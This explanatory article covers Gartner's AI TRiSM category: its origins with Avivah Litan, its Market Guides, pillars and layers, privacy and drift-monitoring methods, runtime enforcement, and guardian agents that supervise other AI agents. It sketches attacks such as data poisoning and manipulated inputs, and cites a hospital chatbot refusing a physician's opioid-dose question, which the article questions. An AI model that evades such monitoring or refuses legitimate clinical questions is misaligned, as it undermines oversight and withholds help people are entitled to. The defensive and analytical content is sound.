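# AI TRiSM: Gartner's category for AI trust, risk and security management

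## How Gartner and Avivah Litan created the category

AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM) is a name for the tools and practices that keep an organisation's AI reliable, secure and within policy. The research company Gartner introduced the name and since 2021 has used it to describe the market for software that explains a model's outputs, monitors the model for errors after release, protects it from attack and keeps private data from leaking through it. Buyers might include a bank that uses a model to score loan applications or an insurer whose staff paste customer records into a chatbot. Gartner tells buyers what kinds of product exist but makes none of them, and many sellers of AI security and governance software now describe their products in Gartner's terms.

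### What Gartner sells

Gartner makes most of its money from subscriptions that give clients its research and conversations with the analysts who write it. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, revenue that year was $6.5 billion, including $5.1 billion from the research business, which it calls Insights, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting. About 13,300 enterprises subscribe, and the unit that sells to IT leaders and their teams accounts for over three quarters of contract value. Technology vendors, whose products the analysts write about, are also customers and accounted for a little under a quarter of contract value in 2024, according to Gartner. Only clients get the full reports, so other readers have to rely on press releases, interviews, blog posts and the passages vendors choose to quote.

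The best-known kind of Gartner report is the Magic Quadrant, which compares the vendors in an established market on a chart. According to Gartner's *FAQ*, analysts rate each vendor on 15 weighted criteria and combine the ratings into two scores. "Ability to execute" covers the vendor's product, viability and customer experience. "Completeness of vision" covers its strategy and understanding of the market. The chart plots one score against the other, and a vendor's position makes it a Leader, a Challenger, a Visionary or a Niche Player.

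Gartner writes a Market Guide when a market is so new that products and buyers' requirements are still shifting, or so old that the products have become interchangeable. The guide defines the market, sets out what clients can expect from it in the short term and describes some "representative vendors", which the analysts choose as examples of what is on offer. It does not rank them, so being a representative vendor is a much weaker distinction than being a Leader.

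The AI TRiSM reports are Market Guides, so they mainly define the category. Gartner has commercial reasons to define markets early. In a post to vendors, its ombuds office said that covering markets was one of the most valuable things the company does for buyers, vendors and investors, and that clients were asking for more on emerging markets (Gartner, 2025).

### Litan, MOST and the first guide

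Avivah Litan came to AI from fraud and payments. According to her Gartner staff biography, *Avivah Litan*, she spent 15 years as a senior manager running financial systems at the World Bank and also worked as a journalist and columnist for the Washington Times. Datos Insights, a research and advisory firm, now lists her as a fellow and adviser and describes her Gartner work in the past tense. According to the firm, she led Gartner's research on user and entity behavior analytics, software that learns how each account or machine normally behaves and flags departures from that pattern. She also devised a framework called the "Five Layers of Fraud Prevention", according to the same source.

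Litan applied methods from her older field to AI. In SiliconANGLE's *How to manage artificial intelligence risk and security* (June 2022), she advised companies to catch poisoned training data with techniques from fraud, anomaly and bot detection.

AI TRiSM traces back to a post Avivah Litan published on 21 January 2021 about managing AI risk within a Gartner framework called MOST. A summary survives in G5 Cybersecurity's *Gartner Blog Network*. Litan wrote that risk management is "generally an afterthought" in AI projects. She wanted companies to form teams of legal, compliance, data, security and privacy staff to decide together how explainable a model had to be. She also wanted a staff education campaign, a data protection programme, and specific defences against adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs or training data to make a model fail.

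The 2022 article expands the same advice into a series of steps. A company should first list every model it uses, including those inside software it has bought, and note which models depend on which. It should then rank them by their effect on operations. Next, it should make them as explainable as it can, so that risk managers can reason about them, and keep checking them through development, testing and use.

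Gartner published a more security-focused version on 12 June 2021. In *How to Make AI Trustworthy*, Moore (2021) recommended "two new risk management pillars" in addition to the measures companies already used against threats. These are different from the four pillars of the 2023 guide, which are categories of software. The article listed threats that ordinary software does not face in the same form. Someone can poison a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. An outsider can work out a model's logic by querying it repeatedly. A thief can steal the training data or the model. Litan, quoted in the article, said that standards and tools were still in development and that most organisations had been "left largely on their own".

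Shortly before the first guide came out, Gartner said in a blog post, reprinted in FutureCIO's *How far can you trust your AI?*, that the products in the guide "implement" the measures of the MOST framework. This turned the framework's list of tasks for an organisation into a list of products it could buy, although Gartner warned that companies had to decide who was responsible for AI risk before they installed anything.

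The first *Market Guide for AI Trust, Risk and Security Management* followed on 1 September 2021. ModelOp (2021), a vendor, described its contents two months later. Gartner divided the market into five segments:

- explainability, which means giving reasons for a model's behaviour that a particular audience can follow;
- data anomaly detection, the search for odd or corrupted data going into a model;
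- ModelOps, or model operationalization, the governance and management of models through their whole life;
- adversarial attack resistance;
- data protection.

Gartner's definition of ModelOps covered not only machine learning but also decision models built on rules, optimisation or knowledge graphs. The guide also included a pyramid showing the market evolving in five phases, from the tools of 2021 to a vision of convergence. Gartner expected that in the next phase the five segments would condense into two, ModelOps and data protection. Presumably Gartner thought that explaining models, monitoring them and hardening them against attack would become one job, and protecting data another.

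ModelOp welcomed this forecast enthusiastically, but it sells ModelOps software and so had a commercial interest in it. The forecast itself was Gartner's, and it did not come true on schedule. The next edition still had four categories: explainability and model monitoring, ModelOps, AI application security, and privacy.

That second edition appeared in January 2023. ITPro Today's *How Can You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) carries Gartner's post announcing it, dated 24 January. The third edition rearranged the market into four layers of technical functions. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* cites it with the date 18 February 2025 and six authors, Litan first. Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025) confirms that there are three editions.

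As of early December 2026, the February 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Gartner has since covered a neighbouring market. It published its first Market Guide for Guardian Agents, AI agents that supervise other AI agents, on 25 February 2026, according to an article a vendor contributed to The Hacker News.

### Trend lists and Hype Cycles

Gartner's yearly list of strategic technology trends reaches a much wider public than its Market Guides, whose readers are already looking to buy. AI TRiSM first appeared on the list in October 2022, when Gartner announced its trends for 2023. Gartner (2022) supported the choice with a survey in the United States, Britain and Germany, in which 41% of organisations reported having had an AI privacy breach or security incident. AI TRiSM was also on the list for 2024, which Gartner (2023) announced in October 2023.

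AI TRiSM has since dropped off Gartner's list of top strategic technology trends. Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2026* (2025) has "AI security platforms" instead. The 2027 list, which Gartner unveiled in October 2026, includes neither AI TRiSM nor AI security platforms. 凤凰网's *Gartner发布2027十大技术趋势* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives all ten entries, of which the closest to AI TRiSM is "AI agent identity". Gibson (2026), in *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027*, explains that this means replacing an agent's standing passwords and keys with access that a policy grants when the agent needs it. Trend lists favour new topics, so AI TRiSM's absence is weak evidence that interest in the subject has faded. Still, the newer entries are narrower than AI TRiSM and closer to products that a company could buy.

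Gartner also places technologies by maturity on a curve called the Hype Cycle. Interest begins at the "Innovation Trigger" and climbs to the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", where Gartner says there is "still more hype than proof". It then falls into the "Trough of Disillusionment" before recovering more slowly. AI TRiSM was on the curve for artificial intelligence by June 2024, when Gartner (2024) rated its benefit "High", one step below the top rating of "Transformational". In August 2025, Gartner (2025) said AI TRiSM and multimodal AI dominated the Peak among the innovations it expected to reach mainstream adoption within five years.

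On 21 July 2026, Gartner published its first Hype Cycle devoted to AI governance, with 32 innovations on it. Software Strategies Blog's *34% of enterprises govern AI with policies they only partly follow* (2026) reports that AI TRiSM again has a High benefit rating and is two to five years from mainstream adoption, along with a dozen other High-rated entries. AI guardrails, AI gateways and AI governance platforms have their own entries, although AI TRiSM was meant to be the collective name for much of what these tools do. Guardrails are closer to mainstream adoption, at under two years.

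The main AI Hype Cycle for 2026 also focuses on control. In the public summary, Gartner (2026) stresses governance, agent identity and "AI observability", which means continuously recording what AI systems do so that silent failures are noticed. The summary does not mention AI TRiSM. The concerns Litan raised in 2021 have become central to Gartner's AI research, but her name for them is now one of many labels.

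### The case for a separate category

Companies already had firewalls, access controls, data protection tools and people to run them, so it was not obvious why AI needed its own category of risk software.

Litan's answer begins with how AI fails. Access controls limit who can use a credit-scoring model, but they don't stop it from turning down the wrong applicants because its training data was skewed. In the 2022 article she urged security chiefs to stop thinking of AI as "like any other app". Even the specialists who built a model often don't understand its inner workings, and its results can get worse as conditions change, without an attack. Gartner has held to this view. When AI TRiSM reached the Peak in 2025, Gartner analyst Haritha Khandabattu said that AI brought challenges "that conventional controls don't address".

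In the 2021 blog post, she also complained of a "production-first mentality," in which companies struggled so hard to get models into use that they left risk for later. In January 2023, ITPro Today reported Gartner's remark that most enterprises applied AI TRiSM tools only after deploying a model, which Gartner called shortsighted. The criticism seems right, but it does little to justify a separate category, because security engineers have said the same about ordinary software for decades.

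The arrival of ChatGPT gave Litan a better argument. By the spring of 2023, some technology and business leaders were calling for a pause in training AI systems. In Gartner's *Why Trust and Security are Essential for the Future of Generative AI* (2023), an interview of 20 April, the interviewer asked Litan whether organisations should keep exploring generative AI or whether a pause was warranted. She replied that "generative AI development is not stopping" and that organisations needed a strategy for AI TRiSM now. Her answer was advice to buyers, who have no say in what the laboratories train, and it did not address the merits of a pause.

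Litan added that buyers could do only so much. Model providers said they had trained their models to refuse malicious requests, and they emphasized red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But they gave customers no effective way to audit the security controls, so customers had to put "their full trust" in the provider. She therefore called for a new class of tools to sit between a company's users and whoever hosts the model.

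Those tools barely existed, so for generative AI in early 2023 the category described a need more than a set of products. Litan said in the same interview that nothing on the market gave users systematic privacy assurances or effective filtering of what passed between them and the models. Gartner had been more optimistic three months earlier. Its post on the second guide said that explainability, monitoring and application security tools could and should be used on any model, "to keep solution providers honest". (The post also wrongly described ChatGPT as open source.) Litan's statement and Gartner's can both be true, since a tool may test a chatbot's answers without being able to filter them.

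In a 2021 Gartner article, Moore wrote that most attacks on normal software also work on AI, so the security tools that companies already own protect AI too. Moore added that these tools limit the damage when well-meaning users introduce mistakes, and that tools for protecting sensitive data help against biased training. Litan never disputed this. In 2022 she advised putting a full set of conventional controls around AI models and then adding measures specific to AI, such as training a model to tolerate adversarial inputs. In April 2023 she suggested that companies use firewalls to block access to ChatGPT, event monitoring systems to spot policy breaches and web gateways to watch for forbidden connections. She recommended that people review all of the output by hand to catch wrong or biased answers.

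The claim holds in a narrow form, because existing controls could govern who reached a model and, to a fair extent, what data went into it, but could not evaluate its output. That gap is a good reason to want new functions, but it does not settle whether they belong in a separate market or in the next release of security products that companies already have.

The better argument for a single category spanning explainability, security and privacy is organisational. Responsibility for AI risk was spread across legal, compliance, development, privacy and security departments, and many issues were "falling through the organizational cracks", according to the 2021 post. Jeremy D'Hoinne, another Gartner analyst, made the same point in September 2023, when Gartner (2023) called AI TRiSM "a team sport" that no single business unit could lead. A shared name gives those departments a common subject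 to discuss, but it is less clear whether the category makes sense as a single purchase.

Gartner had little evidence of harm at first. In a post that FutureCIO reprinted, it conceded that companies typically had no readily available proof that mistakes or attacks were degrading their models, and explained that most could not know because they were not monitoring deployed models. It cited a survey by FICO and Corinium in which only a fifth of respondents actively monitored their models in production for fairness and ethics. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim of harm hard to refute, since an absence of incidents counts as a sign of poor monitoring.

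The 2022 survey gave stronger evidence about incidents than about the benefits of managing AI risk. It found that organisations which actively managed AI risk got more projects into production and more value out of them, but this is only a correlation, and well-run companies may simply do both. According to Mindgard's summary of the 2025 guide, deliberate attacks on enterprise AI were still relatively rare, while internal data exposures were frequent and harm from unconstrained chatbots was well documented. Conventional data controls already deal with some of those exposures but do little about the chatbots.

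## The four pillars and how each works

Litan wrote the second Market Guide, dated 16 January 2023, with Jeremy D'Hoinne, Bart Willemsen and Sumit Agarwal. Its four pillars are explainability and model monitoring, ModelOps, AI application security, and privacy. Seldon, a vendor in the guide, quotes it at some length. The quoted passages define terms and list functions but don't explain the methods, which mostly come from statistics, cryptography and machine learning research and are older than the AI TRiSM category.

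A bank's loan-scoring model can illustrate what the tools do, though the example is not Gartner's. The model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and length of credit history, to estimate the probability of default, and the bank refuses the loan if that probability is above a certain level. Suppose the model combines several hundred decision trees. Such models usually predict defaults better than a simple formula does, but nobody can follow how they reach a score.

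### Explainability

An explanation has to suit its audience under Gartner's definition, which Seldon quotes. An academic survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), had already defined explainable AI in nearly the same words. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them, a developer looks for variables the model shouldn't rely on, and an auditor looks for patterns across thousands of decisions. The law sometimes requires an explanation. In India, the central bank's Fair Practices Code obliges lenders to give the main reasons for a rejection in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

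An explanation tool takes the finished model and one applicant's data, and returns a list of factors with weights. SHAP, one of the two most common methods, uses game theory to divide the score among the inputs. Suppose a model uses only income and debts, and gives the average applicant a 10% risk of default and one applicant 25%. If the tool fixes her income and averages over everyone's debts, the estimate is 14%. If it fixes only her debts, the estimate is 18%. Income therefore adds 4 points (14 minus 10) when it comes first and 7 points (25 minus 18) when it comes second, and SHAP credits it with the average, 5.5. Debts get 9.5 by the same method, and the two add up to the 15 points that separate her from the average applicant.

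LIME, the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's score for each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision, such as asking for a smaller loan.

These methods often disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng built a default model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and explained it with both SHAP and LIME. The methods shared 80% of their top ten factors but ranked them differently. Because few applicants can read a table of weights, Pratama and Tseng had a language model explain the top factors in prose. In a case they audited, it described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the weights showed them lowering it. One case doesn't show how often such errors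 occur, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The more important problem is that the system restricted the language model's input but didn't check its output.

There is also a mathematical limit to what the explanation of a single decision can reveal about a model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, its SHAP values for one applicant reveal nothing about how it would treat others, although they do reveal something if the tree is known to be shallow. So the bank cannot infer from one rejected applicant's SHAP values that a slightly richer applicant would have got the loan, unless it also knows that the model is simple or that its scores change smoothly.

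A bank could avoid much of this by using a model simple enough to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes research on scoring systems that add up a few whole-number points. It also cites a finding that explanations of credit models become less stable as one of the two outcomes becomes rarer. This is a problem for lenders because default probabilities of 1% to 10% are common, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

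### Model monitoring

Gartner put monitoring in the same pillar as explainability. Explainability covers why a model produces its outputs, and monitoring looks for changes once the model is in use. Seldon lists checks for drift, unfairness, leaked data, poisoned data and a model's use of unauthorized data among the monitoring functions.

A bank can check a loan model by counting defaults. If it lends to 100 people with an average predicted default probability of 5%, about five should default. But the bank has to wait about 12 months for the result, according to du Pisanie and colleagues. Lenders therefore also compare today's applicants with those in the model's training data. If the two groups differ a lot, the bank has reason to doubt the scores before any borrower has missed a payment.

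The usual measure is the population stability index, which long predates AI TRiSM and is not Gartner's. The bank divides applicants into bands, takes the share in each band when it built the model (expected) and the share now (actual), and adds up (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected). Suppose the model has three score bands:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
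| Low risk | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. So this counts as a small change, even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by three quarters. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose another measure, based on effect sizes, which gives 0.225 for the same figures, well above their 0.1 threshold for practical significance.

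They also report criticism of the index itself. The rule of thumb ignores the number of applicants and bands, and the index becomes infinite if one band is empty in either period. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, are too sensitive to sample size, so with enough data they flag trivial changes. In one of the paper's examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable.

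A drift alert also doesn't show what caused the drift, so someone has to investigate. For example, if a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file, every applicant gains an extra enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody has become a worse borrower.

Gartner's public pages do not help a bank choose between these measures. *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* calls for continuous monitoring, validation and testing, and *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* calls for controls that a company can enforce while the AI runs. Neither names a specific test or a value at which a model fails.

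The other checks need similar judgement. To look for bias, the bank compares approval rates or errors between groups, such as men and women. Lenders usually may not use sex or race as inputs to a credit model, so the bank has to hold data for the check that it must keep out of the model. "Data leakage" can mean that private data has escaped. In machine learning it can also mean that a model was trained on information that won't be available for real decisions, such as a collections note written after the borrower defaulted, which inflates its test results. To find poisoned data, tools search for records that do not fit the usual pattern.

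Robust Intelligence (2023), which Gartner listed as an explainability and monitoring vendor, argued that monitoring reveals problems only after a model has failed in use, and that it tracks too few measures to find weaknesses during development. As an alternative, the company sold hundreds of automated tests to run throughout development and use, plus a filter to keep bad data away from the model.

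The objection is partly right. By the time the index reaches 0.14, the bank may have scored thousands of people with a model built for a different population. But most of the defaults are still months away, so the bank can tighten its lending before it takes the losses. A test before release could have shown that the model handles high-risk applicants badly, but not that more of them were about to apply. Arize AI, which sells monitoring, quotes the guide's argument that live data also contains attacks, typing errors and process mistakes. Most of these don't exist until people start using the model, so the bank has good reason to pay for both testing and monitoring.

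### ModelOps

The bank uses ModelOps software to manage decisions about what to do with a model after a drift alert and to track which version is running. Gartner's *Artificial Intelligence Model Operationalization (ModelOps)* distinguishes ModelOps from MLOps, which covers only machine learning models, and from AIOps, which means using AI to run IT systems. Because ModelOps is not limited to machine learning, the bank's handwritten lending rules belong in the same system as its decision trees.

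The bank enters each model into the software with a record of its purpose, owner, training data and test results. Gartner recommended in the 2023 guide that companies also document how far they must control a model's bias. The software keeps an inventory of the models, sends each new version to its approvers, stores the old versions and logs every change. An earlier Gartner definition, quoted by CIO Wiki, adds champion-challenger testing, which compares a new model with the current one, and rollback, which restores an earlier version.

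In the example, the bank retrains its model on recent applicants and registers the result as version 4. The bank keeps using version 3, the champion, to make decisions while version 4, the challenger, scores the same applications in the background. If the risk committee is satisfied with the comparison, it approves the switch, and the log records who approved it, when and on what evidence. If version 4 then starts rejecting applicants for no good reason, the bank can go back to version 3 within minutes.

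Going back to the previous version does not undo the refusals, though, and here that version is the one that had drifted. The trial is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the bank needs about a year to find out who defaults and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

An inventory covers only the models that somebody has registered. Litan's *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective* reported survey results showing that organisations had deployed hundreds or thousands of models that IT leaders could not explain. Models inside purchased software are especially easy to miss.

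ModelOps also assumes that the company controls the model. If the bank drafts its rejection letters with a chatbot that another company hosts, it can record that it uses the chatbot and test the letters. But it can't inspect the training data or approve the host's next version, and it can return to an old version only while the host keeps one available. Gartner acknowledged a similar limit in a January 2023 post carried by ITPro Today, which said that companies could not govern open-source models with ModelOps tools. But its example was ChatGPT, where the limit comes from hosting. For models that really are open, nearly the opposite is true, because a bank can download such a model, keep a fixed copy and put it through the same approvals as its own.

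### AI application security

The bank must also protect the model from people who want it to give wrong answers. According to Seldon, Gartner advised companies to start by examining everything an attacker could reach, including purchased applications that contain AI, and to prioritize dealing with manipulated inputs.

An applicant, or a broker acting for many, may adjust the details on a form until a bad risk scores as a good one. Someone with access to the bank's records may corrupt the training data, for example by marking bad loans as repaid, so that the next version learns to approve similar ones. Security tools compare incoming applications and training records with normal patterns, and block suspicious ones or hold them for a person to check. Other tools attack a copy of the model before release and report where it failed. Developers can then train the model on manipulated examples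 to make it more resistant to them.

All of this depends on telling an attack from ordinary variation. An honest application from someone with an unusual career can look like a doctored one, so a stricter filter catches more fraud but also turns away more honest people. Slow poisoning can look like drift. The pillars can also conflict. For example, if a rejection letter gives clear reasons, a fraudster can learn from it which details to change.

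Companies took up security tools sooner than tools for the other pillars. Gartner (2023) surveyed 150 IT and security leaders in April 2023 about the risks of generative AI and found that 34% were using or implementing AI application security tools, compared with 26% for privacy-enhancing technologies, 25% for ModelOps and 24% for model monitoring. All respondents worked at organisations that were using, planning or exploring generative AI, so the figures for companies in general were probably lower.

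### Privacy

The bank needs years of customers' financial records to build its model, but its privacy officers may refuse to release them. Anonos, a privacy vendor, quotes a warning from the guide that promising AI projects often falter at this first step. The tools in the privacy pillar alter sensitive data so that developers or outside partners can use it with less exposure.

Masking replaces names and account numbers with blanks or codes. It is cheap but weak on its own, because someone can identify people by combining the masked records with public ones, as Gartner's *Safeguarding Privacy with Synthetic Data* (2024) points out.

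To make synthetic data, software learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates artificial customer records that follow them. Developers can then work on the loan model without opening a real person's file. But the software may reproduce real customers if it learns the records too closely, and if it learns them too loosely it loses rare cases, including the defaults the model has to predict. Gartner suggests using differential privacy to keep the risk of re-identification very low.

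Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee. Take a procedure M that includes some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one customer can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε (epsilon) is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether a given customer was in the data. The factor rises to about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5, where the privacy guarantee is very weak.

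A smaller epsilon makes the bank's published figures less accurate. To publish the number of defaults at a branch, the bank can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the published number is off by about ten on average, which doesn't matter for a count of 7,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. The guarantee also weakens with each release, so two releases from the same data at 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of 0.2. And the guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. If the data show that people in some trade often default, anyone who knows a customer's trade can still infer that the customer is more likely to default.

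Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data. A bank can encrypt a loan application and send it to an outside company, which runs the loan model on it without decrypting it and returns an encrypted score that only the bank can read. This takes far more computing than running the model on unencrypted data. The company also cannot check the application for manipulation because it cannot read the contents.

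Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three banks want to know how much one customer owes them in total. If the customer owes one bank 40, that bank splits the figure into three random parts that add up to 40, such as 70, −55 and 25. It keeps one part and gives one to each of the other banks, which do the same with their own figures. Each bank then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total debt, but no bank has seen another's figure. The result itself can still reveal private data. If there were only two banks, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

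In her 2022 article for SiliconANGLE, Litan recommended homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation more for exchanging data with outside organisations than for protecting it from a company's own staff. Enveil, which Gartner listed in the 2023 guide, sells software that uses both methods to train and run models on encrypted data. None of the five techniques makes the loan model fairer or more accurate.

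### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Ten days after Gartner's guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, which it describes as voluntary guidance for designing, developing, using and evaluating AI. According to the reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, the framework has four functions. Govern means setting up responsibility for AI risk, Map means identifying the risks in context, Measure means assessing them, and Manage means ranking and responding to them. NIST (2023) calls the framework a living document and has been revising it.

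ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI responsibly. According to IEC (2023), which co-publishes it, the standard is for organisations that provide or use AI. Organisations can seek certification against it (BSI, *ISO/IEC 42001*).

These documents set out what an organisation should do, while Gartner's pillars group the products it can buy, so the two do not match one to one. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) tries to pair them, but it links explainability to an "Explain" function that the NIST framework does not have. In the bank's case, drift and fairness checks would fall under NIST's Measure function, and retraining or withdrawing the model would fall under Manage. A ModelOps log could give an ISO auditor evidence that the bank follows its own approval procedure. The bank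 would probably need several products for all this. Gartner said in its 2021 guide, which HPE quotes, that most AI platforms would not provide every function.

A bank has to do much of the work in NIST's Govern and Map functions itself, because no vendor sells it. Someone at the bank has to decide who is accountable for the model, which applicants it could harm and how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable. The NIST framework also lacks the thresholds missing from Gartner's public pages. NIST wrote it for every sector and use, so a lender has to decide for itself whether an index of 0.14 is a reason to stop using the model.

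## From four pillars to four layers, and to AI agents

The four pillars suit a bank that builds its own loan model and can explain, test and retrain it. They suit an assistant built into purchased office software less well, because the bank doesn't control the assistant. The third Market Guide, from February 2025, is organised around what a company can control regardless of who made the model: which AI systems it runs, what data they can access, and what passes in and out of them.

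### The layers and the mandatory features

Gartner draws the four layers as a pyramid. From the top, they are:

- AI governance, which keeps an inventory of AI systems, documents them and tests them before and after release;
- AI runtime inspection and enforcement, which checks inputs, outputs and actions as they happen and blocks or changes those that break policy;
- information governance, which classifies data and limits who and what can read it;
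- infrastructure and stack, which covers network and cloud security, the management of access keys, and confidential computing, where special hardware shields data even while a program works on it.

According to Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, Gartner regards the top two layers as new to AI and as partly merging into a separate market. Gartner describes the bottom two as traditional technology focused on AI. In 2021, it had forecast that a different pair, ModelOps and data protection, would merge.

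The number of layers varies by source. Gartner's public page about AI risk lists five "technology functions" because it adds traditional technology protection, meaning tools that aren't specific to AI. *Demystifying AI TRiSM*, a guide to the pyramid by the vendor PointGuard AI, is inconsistent: it lists five layers but then says the company's product spans "all four". The fifth function makes little practical difference because companies already have that security. But Gartner also says that information governance and infrastructure serve both AI and non-AI systems, so a bank probably already pays for much of three of the five functions.

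The guide also sets four mandatory features, which Mindgard lists. An AI catalogue is an inventory of every model, agent and application in use, including those inside purchased software. Data mapping records what data each system uses for training, for tuning and as context for its answers. Continuous assurance and evaluation repeatedly tests performance, reliability and security. The fourth feature, runtime inspection and enforcement, has the same name as its layer. None of the four is specific to infrastructure, which fits Gartner's view that the new market lies higher up the pyramid.

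### Where the pillars went

Most of the 2023 functions remain under other headings. The placements below are based on Mindgard's description of the layers and a longer one in *What is AI TRiSM and Why It's Essential* (Joynt, 2025), written for the data security vendor Securiti.

| 2023 pillar | Place in the 2025 layers |
|---|---|
| Explainability and model monitoring | Explanations and repeated tests in AI governance; live monitoring in the runtime layer |
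| ModelOps | AI governance, as the catalogue, documentation and approvals |
| AI application security | Tests before release in AI governance; blocking of attacks in the runtime layer |
| Privacy | Information governance, with confidential computing in infrastructure |

Explainability lost the most prominence. It was in the name of a pillar in 2023, but Joynt mentions it only as something that some governance products may include. For privacy, the 2023 tools altered data so that developers could use it safely, while the 2025 layer mostly controls which people and systems may read it. The bank's loan model still needs the older tools, because the bank must give rejected applicants reasons. Gartner's page still defines AI TRiSM partly by an older list of functions, including model transparency, anomaly detection and resistance to adversarial attacks.

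The governance layer has since become its own market. Gartner published a Market Guide for AI governance platforms in November 2025, according to Monitaur's *2025 Gartner Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms (AIGPs)* (2025). A Magic Quadrant followed on 16 June 2026, according to Truyo, one of the companies in it. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) sorted spending on securing AI into application security, usage control, governance platforms, gateways (checkpoints through which a company routes its AI traffic) and other spending. A buyer who starts from the four layers therefore has to translate them into other product names before shopping.

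### One request through the layers

Suppose a marketing employee at the bank asks an in-house assistant which local businesses have fallen behind on their loans. The bank's catalogue already lists the assistant, its owner and the outside model it calls. The data map shows that the assistant searches the bank's shared folders.

The runtime software reads the question first. It looks for customer data that shouldn't leave the bank and for attempts to make the assistant break its rules, and finds neither. The assistant then searches with the employee's access rights, so it can't read credit files she can't open. But a colleague in the credit department has saved a spreadsheet of late payers in a folder open to all staff. The assistant finds it and drafts an answer.

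The spreadsheet carries a label restricting it to credit staff. The runtime software compares the label with the employee's role, blocks the draft and notifies her that policy doesn't allow the answer. It logs the question, the document and the rule, and alerts the security team, who can move the spreadsheet somewhere safer. Throughout, the infrastructure layer protects the access keys and the connection to the model's host.

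But the assistant sends the spreadsheet to the outside model before the software blocks the answer, so checking only questions and answers can't keep the data inside the bank. Joynt lists 13 kinds of event that a company should monitor, including document retrieval and the assistant's message to the model. The bank would have needed to compare the label with the employee's role when the assistant found the file.

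Some policies are too vague to enforce by comparing labels. *The AI Wild West is Over*, an article in a consultancy's journal, describes a hospital chatbot that refuses a physician's question about excessive opioid doses but answers the same question from a compliance officer. An AI model that has learned the hospital's acceptable-use policy decides whether the chatbot answers. The article presents this as a success, but a physician may have a good clinical reason to ask, such as treating an overdose.

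False alarms like that one add up because most requests follow policy. Suppose the bank's staff send 10,000 requests a day and ten of them break policy. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of the rest raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. The security team may start to ignore the alarms, or loosen the rules until the software misses more real violations.

Checks also take time. If the assistant shows its answer word by word, the software must either hold the text back until there is enough to check or risk showing part of an answer that it later blocks. Gartner expects companies to replace separate detectors with unified systems that merge their risk scores. Mindgard says this should reduce the delay and improve accuracy.

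If the colleague in the credit department had forgotten the label, the employee would have got her answer and nobody would have received an alert. Joynt warns that tools sampling only some of a company's files can miss sensitive details deep inside documents, and that labels and access rights often get lost when someone copies data into an AI system. Gartner therefore calls better data classification and access management a prerequisite for adopting AI tools. This work on ordinary files is slow, and much of it would be worth doing even if the bank had no AI.

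The layers also do nothing about a system the bank doesn't know it has. If the employee photographs the spreadsheet and gives it to a chatbot on her own phone, the request never passes through the runtime software. Discovery tools can scan the bank's networks and accounts for AI missing from the catalogue, but her phone may not be connected to either.

### Guardian agents

An assistant that only answers questions can leak data or mislead people. An AI agent can also change a customer's record or approve a refund, and it may do so hundreds of times before anyone checks. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) promoted guardian agents as the remedy. In the announcement, Litan argued that "humans cannot keep up" with errors and attacks in systems of agents that communicate very quickly. Gartner described three uses for guardian agents: reviewers check AI-generated content, monitors track actions so that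 a person or another AI system can follow up, and protectors change or block actions in progress.

Estimates of how many companies had this problem in 2025 vary by survey. In Gartner's May poll of 147 IT leaders, only 4% had deployed more than a dozen agents. A 2025 survey by Team8, an investment firm, found that nearly 70% of enterprises were running agents, according to the vendor article in The Hacker News. That article counts any system that can "answer and act" as an agent, but Litan's point about speed applies to far fewer systems.

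Litan and six colleagues wrote the February 2026 Market Guide for Guardian Agents, according to Bigeye's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026). Holistic AI quotes Gartner's definition, which places these agents inside AI TRiSM as "a blend of AI governance and AI runtime controls". The guide requires features in three areas that closely follow the 2025 list. Visibility and traceability covers the catalogue and the maps, while continuous assurance and runtime enforcement keep their names. The main change is that supervision now applies to agents and their actions.

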